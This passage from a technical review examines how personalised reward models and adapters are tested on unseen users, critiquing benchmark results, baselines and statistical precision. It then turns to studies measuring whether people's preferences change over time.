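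Either average can hide users for whom the model works badly. *One Adapts to Any* therefore also reports average accuracy for the 10%, 20% and 50% of users on whom the model is least accurate. On PRISM, its own method averaged 64.9% across unseen users but only 37.9% across the worst tenth, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

That last figure can mislead, because some users score lowest partly by chance. Even if the model had a 65% chance of a correct prediction for every user, and each user had ten test pairs, the worst tenth would average about 37%. A figure of 37.9% therefore doesn't prove that the model is less accurate for a particular group of people. Comparing two methods on their worst tenths is safer, because chance affects both in the same way. A developer could also identify the worst-served users from half of their test pairs and report the accuracy on the other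 half. In TL;DR, each annotator has nearly 2,000 test pairs, so chance changes a score by only about a point. However, the worst tenth is only two people, because there are 20 annotators.

The number of unseen users also limits how precise the average is. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) tests adaptation on five simulated PersonalLLM users, with 50 pairs for adaptation and 200 for scoring, and averages over three adaptation sets. Its shared reward model scores between 87.2% and 94.8% on the five users, with a mean of 92.4%. Given that variation, a different five users could easily move the mean by a point or two, and drawing more adaptation sets for the same five would not reduce this uncertainty.

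These numbers can't be interpreted without a non-personalised baseline trained on the same pairs. On the PersonalLLM users whom Bose and colleagues call "near uniform", VPL predicted unseen users' choices with 92.8% accuracy, slightly below the baseline's 93.1%. An off-the-shelf reward model without this training scored 83.7%. If VPL had been compared only with that model, the nine-point gain from training on the data set would have looked like an effect of personalisation.

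### When the unseen users come from the same recipe

A random split makes the unseen users resemble the seen ones. The people in both halves of PRISM joined the same project and used the same interface, so the test measures how well a model serves the next participant in that project. That is reasonable to test, but a company launching in a new country or opening its product to teenagers faces the harder question of how well the model serves people unlike its current users.

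In PersonalLLM, the new users resemble the earlier ones much more closely. Each simulated user has ten positive weights, one for each reward model, which add up to one and are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution. A small value of the distribution's parameter α puts nearly all the weight on one reward model, and a large value makes the weights nearly equal. Zollo and colleagues used α = 0.05 both for their 1,000 test users and for a database of 10,000 earlier users with 50 pairs each, so the two groups differ only by chance.

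Bose and colleagues set α to 0.001 for their "very diverse" users. The sum of the squares of a user's weights measures how concentrated those weights are. It is 1 if a single reward model has all the weight and 0.1 if all ten have equal weight. At α = 0.001 the average is 0.99, so nearly every user is a copy of one of the ten reward models, and 1,000 seen users include about 100 near-copies of each unseen one. The model has not trained on the new user's data, but it has trained on plenty of data from users who would make almost all the same choices. Even at α = 0.1, the "near uniform" setting, the average is 0.55, so most of a typical user's weight is still on one or two reward models.

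The simulator also favours some methods. It generates users with a weighted sum of ten shared reward functions, which is the same formula LoRe uses. LoRe still has to learn those functions, or something equivalent, from the seen users' choices, but it never has to represent a person who doesn't fit its formula, and real people may well not fit it. If LoRe leads on PersonalLLM, the reason could therefore be that its assumptions match the simulator's, and only a test on real users can distinguish this from a general advantage. Barreto and colleagues' synthetic raters could similarly favour methods that learn features, because the raters are built from 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs.

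The comparisons are also easy. For each prompt, Bose and colleagues take eight responses and pair the one the simulated user scores highest with the one it scores lowest. The simulated user never makes a mistake, whereas real users often choose between two responses they like about equally.

Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users behave like people. They compare their data set to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Telling 120 dog breeds apart was an unrealistic task, but progress on ImageNet carried over to real applications. They also compared the simulated population's answers to survey questions with those of the US public. The population scored 0.839 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, higher than any language model in the original survey study. This supports the realism of the population as a whole, but it does not show that each simulated user has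 a believable set of tastes, which adapting to a new user depends on.

A developer could easily build a stricter version by creating the seen users as mixtures of seven of the reward models and the unseen users as mixtures of the other three. The unseen users would then have tastes not found among the training users, although a method based on weighted sums would still assume the correct form for their preferences.

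### Testing on people unlike those in training

Taking new users from another source makes them less like the training users. *P-GenRM* (2026) trains on the users of one benchmark and tests on people with short histories from a different data set. Because the second data set contains no preferences between responses, six language models write answers to each question and three others score them against a list of what the person cares about. Shenfeld and colleagues learned PReF's shared functions from simulated users, then showed 28 real volunteers 30 pairs of responses each. They used the first 15 choices for adaptation and the last 15 for testing, and the volunteers did not know about the split. Such tests are demanding, but changing the source changes the prompts, the responses and sometimes the scoring as well as the people, so if accuracy falls, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

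*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called Profile-to-PEFT on the same tasks with different people. The method uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes a written summary of a user's history and a few relevant past items, and produces a personal adapter in one pass. The data are people's own past work rather than preference pairs. In some tasks the model classifies items as the person would, for example by tagging films. In another it predicts the person's product ratings, and in the rest it writes headlines, reviews or posts as that person would.

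For each task they built two test groups of the same or nearly the same size, usually 200 people. The first was a random sample that mirrored the whole population. To find the second, they

1. turned each person's profile into a list of numbers with a language model;
2. grouped similar profiles into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that separated them best;
3. gave each cluster a score equal to its average distance from the other clusters divided by one plus its size, so that small and isolated clusters scored highest;
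4. moved the highest-scoring clusters into the test group until it was full, taking only the people furthest from the centre if a whole cluster did not fit;
5. removed everybody else in those clusters from the training data.

The table gives the averages for both groups. ROUGE-L measures how much the generated text overlaps with what the person wrote. The rating error is the average distance between the predicted rating and the person's actual rating on a scale of 1 to 5, so lower is better.

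| Method | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, outlying | ROUGE-L, random | ROUGE-L, outlying | Rating error, random | Rating error, outlying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.5% | 53.2% | 0.207 | 0.211 | 0.452 | 0.465 |
| Shared adapter without user information | 52.2% | 53.6% | 0.214 | 0.221 | 0.398 | 0.410 |
| Retrieved history in the prompt | 50.7% | 53.4% | 0.216 | 0.234 | 0.553 | 0.594 |
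| Summary and retrieved history in the prompt | 56.5% | 56.2% | 0.214 | 0.234 | 0.371 | 0.378 |
| Full history in the prompt | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0.224 | 0.246 | 0.344 | 0.290 |
| Adapter trained on the user's own history | 56.8% | 52.8% | 0.221 | 0.226 | 0.281 | 0.198 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 58.0% | 58.1% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.383 | 0.258 |

Profile-to-PEFT scored almost the same on outlying people as on random ones in classification and writing, and Tan and colleagues conclude that it generalises well. However, the shared adapter, trained on everyone's data without information about the user, did better on the outlying group, so their items were probably somewhat easier. Profile-to-PEFT still beat the shared adapter on this group, but its lead was roughly a quarter smaller on two of the three measures, falling from 5.8 to 4.5 points in accuracy and from 0.030 to 0.022 in ROUGE-L. On ratings the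 lead grew from 0.015 to 0.152, although each of those tests had only about 220 reviews.

Distance from the training users cannot explain all the differences between the groups. An adapter trained directly on a person's own history does not depend on other users, yet its accuracy fell by four points on the outlying group, to slightly below the base model's. Those people's histories may have been less informative.

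On two further data sets, GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well open-ended replies suited the person. Profile-to-PEFT had the highest score each time, with 2.21 for random users and 2.15 for outlying users on Reddit posts, and 2.03 and 1.65 on responses to news articles. However, the news test had only ten people in each group.

Tan and colleagues also tested the model with the wrong profile, a control that would suit any new-user test. With a random user's profile, accuracy on the outlying group fell only from 58.1% to 57.0%, still well above the shared adapter's 53.6%. With shuffled profiles, it fell to 53.5%. Judging by the first result, most of the advantage came from something other than having the right user's profile, but judging by the second, nearly all of it depended on that profile. Comparing the model only with a non-personalised baseline would not have tested whether the right profile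 mattered. For preference pairs, the equivalent control is to adapt the model to one user's choices and score it on another's.

The clusters are based on the text of people's profiles, which may not reflect how their preferences differ. Someone who writes about unusual subjects might like the same kind of answer as everyone else. A developer with preference pairs could instead cluster people by their choices, if many of them had judged the same responses.

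Tan and colleagues also varied the training group. Training on all the available users instead of 20% hardly changed the results, but drawing users from 50 clusters instead of 10 raised the F1 score on outlying people from about 0.51 to 0.56. F1 is a classification score that balances missed labels against false ones. In Barreto and colleagues' bound, more raters reduce the error, but the bound assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve. When the newcomers differ from the training users, recruiting more people of the same kind may add little.

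## What tests on unseen users have found

Personalised reward models often gain several points of accuracy on simulated new users, but they have gained less on real ones, and in some tests they have gained nothing. Much of the evidence on real people comes from PRISM, and three papers report similar tests on it with very different results. Bose and colleagues introduced LoRe in April 2025, *One Adapts to Any* introduced MRM in January 2026, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* introduced VRF later that year. Each paper also reports results for earlier methods. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method ranked correctly.

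| Method | LoRe tests, seen | LoRe tests, unseen | MRM tests, seen | MRM tests, unseen | VRF tests, seen | VRF tests, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, not trained on PRISM | 58.8 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| Non-personalised baseline | 64.0 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
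| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 63.1 | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| MRM | – | – | 65.3 | 65.2 | – | – |
| VRF | – | – | – | – | 62.1 | 61.6 |

In its own paper, LoRe beat the baseline by 10 points for unseen users. It then scored below the baseline by 1.1 points in the MRM tests and 0.5 points in the VRF tests. PAL's gap between seen and unseen users fell from nearly 12 points to 0.3 points, and then to zero.

LoRe's 71.0% was probably an error. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) also obtained lower accuracies for LoRe in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They report, from private correspondence with LoRe's authors, that a bug in the released preprocessing code affected the published numbers. Preprocessing comes before any method runs, so the bug may also have distorted the other rows, including PAL's large gap. The reference model's row is suspicious too. That model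 was trained on neither group, so it should do about equally well on both, but it scored 1.5 points higher for seen users. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large in an average over 20 random splits.

The remaining differences come from how the tests were set up. The LoRe and MRM tests mostly used fixed representations from Skywork-Reward, a reward model with eight billion parameters. The VRF tests fine-tuned all of Qwen3-0.6B, a general language model less than a tenth of that size, which probably explains why most of their figures are lower. They also used a demographically balanced subset of PRISM, paired the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one, and averaged over pairs instead of people. Tuning also differed. Bose and colleagues used the settings from the original PAL and VPL papers, except that they chose PAL's number of prototypes themselves.

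Because of these choices, comparing a 60 in one column with a 64 in another is weak evidence of which method is better. It is fairer to compare each method's lead over the baseline in the same column, and by that measure the results in the two 2026 papers are largely consistent. For unseen users, the earlier methods in the table scored between 2.8 points below the baseline and 0.6 above it. MRM scored 1.0 point above the baseline and VRF 1.4, each in the paper that introduced it. Part of MRM's lead came from using a newer version of Skywork-Reward. With the older version, which most of its competitors used, MRM scored 64.9% and led by 0.7 points.

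*P-GenRM* reports a similar pattern on a filtered version of PRISM, but does not separate seen from unseen users. The filter kept people whose choices seemed especially suited to personalisation. Even so, the baseline scored 63.3%, at least five points more than GPO, VPL or PAL. P-GenRM, which writes out a persona and scoring criteria before judging, scored 65.3%.

### Why the gap between seen and unseen users closed

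In both 2026 papers, the accuracy of every method in the table differed by no more than a point between seen and unseen users. The methods had probably learned little about any individual user, although the small gap could also mean that they generalise well. Accuracy drops on new users when a model has learned things about its training users that it cannot learn about a new user from a few examples. In the MRM tests, LoRe was 1.3 points worse than the baseline even for seen users, and MRM was only a point better, so neither had much personal knowledge to lose. *One Adapts to Any* also concludes that existing methods struggle to extract a strong personal signal from so little data.

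Seen and unseen users also had similar amounts of data in the VRF tests, with about nine pairs for estimating a typical seen user's preferences and slightly more for an unseen user's. The seen users' pairs also helped train the shared parts of the model, but each user contributed a tiny fraction of that training data.

The VRF tests on simulated users included one method, PReF, that learned a lot about its training users. On the most diverse PersonalLLM population, PReF ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly for seen users and 81.1% for unseen users, while the baseline scored about 90% for both. A developer who tested only on seen users would have chosen PReF over the baseline, VPL, PAL and LoRe, even though it was the least accurate of the five for new users.

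PReF's accuracy may also have fallen for reasons other than the users being unfamiliar. Each unseen user had only nine pairs, compared with 45 for each seen user, so a model had less information about them. PReF also normally chooses which questions to ask, but this test gave it a fixed set of answers. When the simulated users had more similar tastes, its accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 90.4%.

### How small a difference PRISM can detect

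Leads of about one point are hard to distinguish from chance on PRISM. Suppose 640 unseen users have four test pairs each, roughly as in the LoRe tests. That makes N = 2,560 pairs. If a model ranks a share p of them correctly, and the pairs are independent, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / N)

With p = 0.64, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends nearly two points either way. Pairs from the same person are not fully independent, because models suit some people better than others. If a model's true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error rises to 1.0 points. The VRF tests had about nine test pairs for each of 623 unseen users, so their standard error is lower, between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

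When two methods are tested on the same pairs, their sampling errors are correlated, so the standard error of the difference between their scores has to be calculated separately. Only pairs on which the methods disagree affect that difference. If they disagree on a share d of the N pairs, the standard error of a small difference is about √(d/N). For d = 0.2 and N = 2,560, it is 0.9 points, so a one-point lead on a single split would be weak evidence that one method is better.

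Averaging over many random splits reduces the standard error, but only to a limit. If PRISM's 1,287 eligible people are randomly split in half 20 times, nearly everyone is an unseen user several times, so the average reflects all of them rather than just 643. With four test pairs per person, the standard error falls from 0.95 to about 0.67 for a method's accuracy, and from 0.9 to about 0.6 for a difference in accuracy. More splits cannot reduce it much further because they add no new people.

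The number that papers print after a ± sign in these tests is the standard deviation of accuracy across splits. In the MRM tests, it was 0.6 points for the baseline on unseen users. When each split tests half the people, this standard deviation is roughly the right standard error for the overall average, provided that only the choice of people varies. Dividing it by the square root of 20, which gives 0.13, would be right only if each split drew new people, but these splits reuse the same ones.

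*One Adapts to Any* reports that MRM's lead over the best competing method is statistically significant. If the significance test treated the 20 splits as independent, it shows that MRM would probably win again on another split of the same people. MRM is less certain to win with another 1,287 people, because its one-point lead over the baseline is less than two standard errors if the methods disagree on a fifth of the pairs. VRF's 1.4-point lead is also small, but it is better supported. On the same assumption, it is more than two standard errors, because each of VRF's users had more test pairs.

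### Testing whether the personal part helps

Comparing a personalised method with a separate baseline leaves open where any difference came from, since the two may also differ in their training. Eldagla and colleagues built a model in which they could switch personalisation off. They call it reward basis decomposition, or RBD. Like LoRe, it gives each person weights on a few shared reward functions, but it splits those weights in two:

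w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the same for every user and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a non-personalised model with the same shared functions. The weights can be negative, so one function can represent a quality that some people like and others dislike.

RBD was tested on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a set of preferences from 15,000 people in five countries. The Community Alignment sample consisted of 200 English-language users who each had at least 50 preference pairs, with a median of 225. RBD ranked about 67% of the test pairs correctly, three percentage points more than the pretrained reward model it started from. Removing the personal terms changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the improvement came from learning what this population liked in general. The personal terms did not help even for people with 200 or more pairs, so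 a shortage of data cannot easily explain the result.

LoRe did worse than the pretrained model on the same data. It ranked 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of the test pairs, which suggests that it had memorised individual choices.

To test new users, Eldagla and colleagues trained the shared parts on 140 people, then fitted the personal term δ_u for 60 others using 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs each. Adding δ_u never improved predictions over the shared direction alone. With five pairs it made them 1.2 points worse because it fitted noise, and with more pairs the difference disappeared. For these 60 people, the shared direction alone was 2.9 points better than the pretrained model, almost the same improvement as for the 140 people used in training.

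On both real data sets, scoring a person's pairs with a direction fitted to someone else worked about as well as using the person's own. For simulated users whose tastes had been planted, a person's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another's. Adding an artificial preference signal to PRISM's data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, so the method can find strong personal preferences with the amount of data that PRISM provides.

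The null result has limits, some of which Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge. The study could have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the model represents in some other way. All the predictions used fixed representations from one reward model. If that model's training discarded details on which people differ, no set of weights could recover them. The new-user test, with sixty people and about 45 test pairs each, was also too small to rule out a gain of one point.

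### Where newcomers have gained

Models have a better chance of adapting to new users on Reddit TL;DR, because each user supplies 50 pairs. Four papers have tested LoRe against the baseline on the dataset's unseen annotators, using 100 training pairs from each seen annotator.

| Tests | Baseline | LoRe | LoRe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe paper, 2025 | 60.0 | 66.2 | 6.2 |
| MRM paper, 2026 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 0.8 |
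| VRF paper, 2026 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 2.0 |
| PerSPL paper, 2026 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 4.1 |

LoRe led every time, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the baseline. LoRe scored almost the same in the MRM and *PerSPL* tests, while the baseline scored 3.5 points lower in the *PerSPL* tests. The baseline's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across runs and was slightly below that of an off-the-shelf reward model. A better-trained baseline would probably have removed much of LoRe's four-point lead in those tests. MRM gained 1.8 points over the stronger baseline in the MRM tests. A gain of one or two points for new users on TL;DR therefore seems a reasonable estimate, although it is based on 20 unseen annotators per split.

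PerSPL, published in October 2026, reports 70.1% accuracy for unseen users on TL;DR, the highest so far among these papers. It also trains on unrated responses by predicting which ones each user would like and keeping only the confident predictions. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, it scored 81.0% for unseen users who supplied 12 pairs each. The baseline scored 78.1%, LoRe 78.4% and MRM 77.2%. Each run had at most 571 test comparisons, so the standard error of each accuracy is at least 1.6 points. The paper calculates its confidence intervals by resampling five training runs rather than people, so they understate the uncertainty about new users.

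Personalisation showed clearer gains with simulated users. On the most diverse PersonalLLM users, LoRe beat the baseline by 6.9 points for new users in its own paper, and VRF beat it by 4.6 in the VRF tests. These simulated users differ sharply from one another and never contradict themselves, which makes their tastes easier to learn. But LoRe, VPL, PAL and PReF all lost to the baseline in the VRF tests, LoRe by 1.9 points. The baseline scored 90.5% in those tests, up from 86.4% in the LoRe tests, perhaps because the VRF tests involved fine-tuning the whole language model.

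### When people disagree more

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three data sets to find out when personalisation is worthwhile. They expected the gain to depend on how much room for personalisation each data set leaves. Besides TL;DR and PersonalLLM, they used P-SOUPS, a synthetic data set whose six users have opposing preferences on expertise, amount of information and style. On every P-SOUPS item, at least one user disagrees with the others, and predicting that a user will agree with the majority is right only 51% to 59% of the time.

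The results fit the prediction. Gains were largest on P-SOUPS, and methods differed by up to 36% where users disagreed strongly. On TL;DR, where people agree much more, nearly all methods performed about equally. The reward-model version of P-DPO performed best overall, but it cannot adapt to new users.

The new-user test therefore needed other methods. On PersonalLLM, GPO used only 30 to 300 of a user's pairs and came close to the accuracy of a separate model trained on 100,000. Data from similar users seems to be a poor substitute for data from the new user. On the same benchmark, using the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the non-personalised one. On PRISM, P-GenRM reached 57.7% when it scored responses only through the preferences of eight similar users, far below the 65.3% it achieved with the person's own history.

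Dong and colleagues' new-user test had only eight simulated users to draw on, all perfectly consistent. It showed that GPO can learn a distinctive taste from 30 examples when the examples contain no mistakes. This success didn't carry over to PRISM, where GPO exactly matched the baseline for unseen users in the MRM tests.

One of those eight simulated users usually disagreed with the majority, and the non-personalised model served this user badly. A separate model trained on the user's own data preserved the unusual preferences, while P-DPO's reward model preserved them only partly. New users with unusual tastes are therefore hard to serve, because training a separate model, the approach that worked best, takes far more of their data than they can supply at first.

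Dong and colleagues also measured how much personalisation weakens a reward model's general abilities, a loss they call the personalisation tax. They took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, trained a copy on each user's preferences, and ran the copies on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. On TL;DR the scores hardly changed. On PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, where personalisation brought larger gains, safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. These copies were trained on a lot of data from each user, so a method that adjusts only a few weights for a new user might lose less. The PRISM comparisons above would not reveal such a loss, because they score only whether the model predicts the person's choices.

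### How much of an adapter has to be personal

Developers can serve a new user with a personal reward model or a personal adapter, such as the commonly used LoRA. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) examined how much of each person's adapter is specific to that person. They used six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark built from people's past writing, ratings and labels, and kept the test users out of the shared training.

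Researchers first compared adapters trained separately for different users. From one group's adapters they extracted 32 shared directions of change, less than 1% of the number available. These directions accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size, whereas random directions accounted for 0.8%. However, when the data was divided at random instead of by person, the resulting directions came within 14 to 21 percentage points of the original ones, so much of the overlap does not depend on who the users are.

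Their own method, LINEUP, keeps most of the adapter shared. It works for a new user as follows.

1. The user's history selects candidates from a bank of 32 shared components.
2. The current question determines which four of the candidates to use, and in what proportions.
3. A personal code of eight numbers, estimated from the history and then refined on it, makes a further correction.

LINEUP scored best on all six tasks, although the private adapters it was compared with had 4.19 million parameters per person. On film tagging, LINEUP was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 61.9% for a private adapter and 47.0% for a model trained for the task without personal information.

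Removing parts of LINEUP shows where the gain came from. Without the eight-number code, its accuracy was still 63.4%. When Sui and colleagues also replaced the components selected by the user's history with random ones, accuracy fell to 49.7%. The new user's history was essential, but mainly for choosing among what the model had learned from other people.

LINEUP's advantage was smaller when the new user had little history. On a news-classification task with a single past record, LINEUP scored 80.6%, a private adapter 79.3% and the model without personal information 78.3%. With the full history, LINEUP reached 82.2%.

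The rankings of methods are no more stable here than on PRISM. Tan and colleagues found that for randomly chosen people, Profile-to-PEFT, which generates an adapter from a user's profile, was slightly more accurate on average than a private adapter. In Sui and colleagues' tests, Profile-to-PEFT was 10 points behind on film tagging and slightly ahead on news.

The film-tagging task, with gains of 15 points or more, supplies different evidence about a person than PRISM and Community Alignment, where the result was null. A LaMP history contains the person's own answers to the same kind of question, such as their tags for other films. A preference pair records only which of two responses someone chose, and many people would have chosen the same one. Even with people's own writing, training on one person's data can give worse results. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) used reward models to pick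 the best of several drafted product reviews, and a model trained on one user's data picked worse drafts than a model trained on everyone's.

A new user who already has some history may not need to compare responses. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a ranking model that uses a profile built from the user's content but none of their preference pairs. On XRec, a benchmark for explaining recommendations, the model chose one of 64 candidate texts and was scored on how closely its choice overlapped with a reference text. On data from Amazon, Yelp and Google, its scores were within the noise of those of VPL, the strongest of the methods that used preference pairs.

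## How much people's preferences change, and how to tell change from noise

How long a model can use what it has learned about a new user's preferences depends on how often people's preferences change. Two recent studies each asked their participants about their preferences more than once, and the findings at first appear to conflict.

### Thirteen weeks of everyday tastes

Li and colleagues ran the shorter study to decide how often the simulated users in HorizonBench should change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences about things like spicy food, crowds, planning and risk on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the six again.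 The study collected 83,024 ratings in all.

An event counted as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average.

Li and colleagues excluded events that participants had delayed, postponed or cancelled, and do not report how often ratings moved that far when no event took place. The 17.5% is therefore the share of events followed by a large movement, not necessarily the share that caused one. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points or more at random, independently of the others, about 17.5% of events would meet the definition anyway. A typical random error of 1.15 points in each rating would produce that 13%. The last column below shows what such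 an error would produce at each threshold, ignoring the ends of the scale.

| Minimum movement in two to five of the six ratings | Observed share of events | Expected from random error alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 80% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 70% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 18% |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2% |

Random error of the same size in every rating would reproduce the headline figure but not the others, because it would produce too many small movements and too few large ones. In the real data, most sets of ratings were steadier than this, and a few moved a long way together. This could be because a minority of events really changed people's preferences, or because a minority of participants answered carelessly.

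The rate also can't be applied to preferences in general, because participants picked the six preferences they expected the event to affect. The study covered only planned events, which excludes illness, redundancy and other surprises. At least 159 of the 160 participants were under 40, and 139 worked in data annotation or AI training. The released data could supply the missing comparison, because participants whose plans fell through usually still rated the six preferences again.

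### Two years of wishes about AI

In the longer study, 530 PRISM participants returned to try models trained on their old data. In 2023, each had written two to five sentences about how AI should behave. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed them those sentences, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that the sentences still held. Participants could edit the text, and 46.8% did. The average edit inserted, deleted or replaced 121 characters, or roughly 20 words.

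These wishes stayed fairly stable while the participants' experience of AI changed a great deal. The share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. When Kirk and colleagues sorted the statements by theme, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

Both results can be correct because the studies asked about different things. A person's general preference can stay the same while the answers that satisfy it change. Suppose Ines wrote in 2023 that an assistant should tell her what she needs and leave out the padding. She could agree with that both before and after starting her statistics course, even though it would mean a short answer before the course and a full worked explanation during it.

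The two methods also bias the results in opposite directions. Asking people for a fresh rating tends to overstate change, because slips and passing moods affect their answers. Change tends to be understated when people are asked whether they agree with their own earlier words, since agreeing takes little thought and they may like to appear consistent. Agreement seems to have been a loose test in PRISM. If both figures cover all participants, at least 38.8% (92.0% + 46.8% − 100%) agreed with their old statement and then altered it, though some of those edits may only have improved the wording. A study that used both methods on the same preferences would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

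### How noise imitates change

Suppose a person has a stable preference between two kinds of answer, and each choice matches it with probability p. Two choices disagree when exactly one of them is a mismatch, which happens with probability

2 × p × (1 − p)

If someone with a stable preference chooses between the same two options twice, and each time independently picks the one they prefer with probability 0.85, the two choices will disagree 25.5% of the time. A researcher who treated every reversal as a preference shift would conclude that about a quarter of preferences had changed when none had.

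Real choices can be noisier than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If their preferences did not change over the three days, the formula gives p = 0.8. Their choices were less consistent when they had first called one response only slightly better, so the researchers tested models only on pairs with a clear preference.

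People can also give different answers within one session when they are asked in different ways. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate four models and rank them after the same conversations. The highest-rated model was also ranked first only 68.8% of the time.

A control period, in which little can have changed, measures this background disagreement. Let D0 be the rate of disagreement over a few days and D the rate over several months. If a share c of preferences reversed in those months, then

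D = D0 + c × (1 − 2 × D0)

because a person who has reversed disagrees with their earlier choice exactly when noise would otherwise have left the two in agreement. Rearranging gives

c = (D − D0) / (1 − 2 × D0)

If disagreement is 25.5% over a few days and 30.4% over several months, then c, the share of preferences that changed, is 10%. Without the few-day period as a control, we might conclude that 30% had changed. The correction assumes that people answer equally carefully in both periods. Each period also needs about 670 independent comparisons for the 4.9-point difference to be twice its standard error, and more if many comparisons come from the same people.

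The formula estimates how many preferences changed but not whose. To find out whether one person has changed, a researcher has to ask about the same preference several times on each occasion. With five questions and p = 0.85, the majority answer matches the true preference 97% of the time. If the preference hasn't changed, the majority answers from two occasions disagree about 5% of the time, compared with 25.5% for single answers. The questions should differ in wording and content, or people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them.

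Asking a third time helps to separate noise from lasting change. If answers vary only because of noise, then across all the cases where the first two answers conflict, the third will match each of them half the time, whatever the error rate, as long as it stays the same. If preferences changed permanently between the first two occasions, the third answer will match the second more often. Li and colleagues kept asking about the preferences linked to earlier events, so their data could support this check too.

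### Four patterns of change

Preferences can change suddenly, gradually, on a recurring schedule or with the context, and these patterns call for different uses of old data. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews formal models of sudden, gradual and context-dependent change. In some models, the parameters behind a person's choices jump to new values. In others, the parameters drift. In a third group, the value of an option depends on a temporary condition such as hunger.

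| Pattern | Invented example | What older choices are worth | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Ines starts her course and wants full explanations from then on | Misleading from the day of the change | Several before and several after |
| Gradual | A language learner wants fewer translations each month | Less and less | A regular series |
| Recurring | An accountant wants terse answers at the end of every tax year | Useful again when the season returns | At least two cycles |
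| Dependent on context | A doctor wants technical detail at work and plain language at home | Useful in the same context | Several contexts in the same weeks |

Measurements in March and June could give the same two answers in all four cases. Telling the cases apart matters because a good remedy for one can be harmful for another. Giving recent choices more weight suits gradual change. But if the accountant makes two comparisons a week and each new one reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, comparisons from last year's busy season keep only about half a percent of their original weight, and the system has to learn the same preference again each year.

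Kanwal and Tran also describe preferences that reverse as a decision gets closer. People often plan to wait for a larger reward while both options are distant, then take the smaller, earlier one once it is available. A user might ask in January for a demanding revision plan and in May for a quick summary. It is debatable whether that user's preferences have changed or the user is giving in to temptation, and the record of choices alone isn't enough to tell.

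Measuring a preference can change it. After choosing between two options, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no firm preference to begin with. Surveying people's tastes every fortnight may therefore create some of the stability or change that the surveys record. A comparison group that answers only the first and last surveys would show how large this effect is.

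### Momentary states and lasting traits

Context may account for much of the variation in how people behave. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who writes one panicked email asking for help and one confident email. The student's underlying personality is the same, but the first email calls for reassurance and the second for a discussion of ideas.

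To measure such variation, they sampled three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different forum. GPT-4o then answered psychological questionnaires as if it were the person who wrote each post, using features that two separate tools had extracted. This gave each post a score on each of 26 scales covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. They estimated that 26% of the variance in these scores was between people, which they call trait, and 74% was between posts by the same person, which they call state.

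That 74% includes measurement error. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) makes the same point and separates behaviour into a stable level, a response to the situation and noise. It adds that psychologists also usually find more variation within people than between them.

The 26% is doubtful as well. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that three posts per person inflate the estimate, because an average of three posts still contains sampling error. The inflation could explain nearly all of it. If posts had nothing to do with who wrote them, averages of three would still vary, with a third of the variance of single posts. Without a correction, the share of variance between people would come out as

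(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25%

Their estimates for individual scales range from 25% to 31%. They argue that the results cannot be noise because the figures are so similar across scales and between the two tools, but an uncorrected calculation would produce the same similarity. Their better evidence is that scores varied with the forum as expected. For example, posts about depression scored higher on neuroticism. But the two tools' scores on the same scale correlated at only 0.06 on average, so the individual scores are very unreliable. The study supports the idea that context matters, but it doesn't establish that context matters three times as much as lasting differences between people.

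A momentary state can also look like a preference shift, for example when a test compares a calm conversation in March with an anxious one in June. To avoid this, the test has to compare the same kind of situation before and after the suspected shift.

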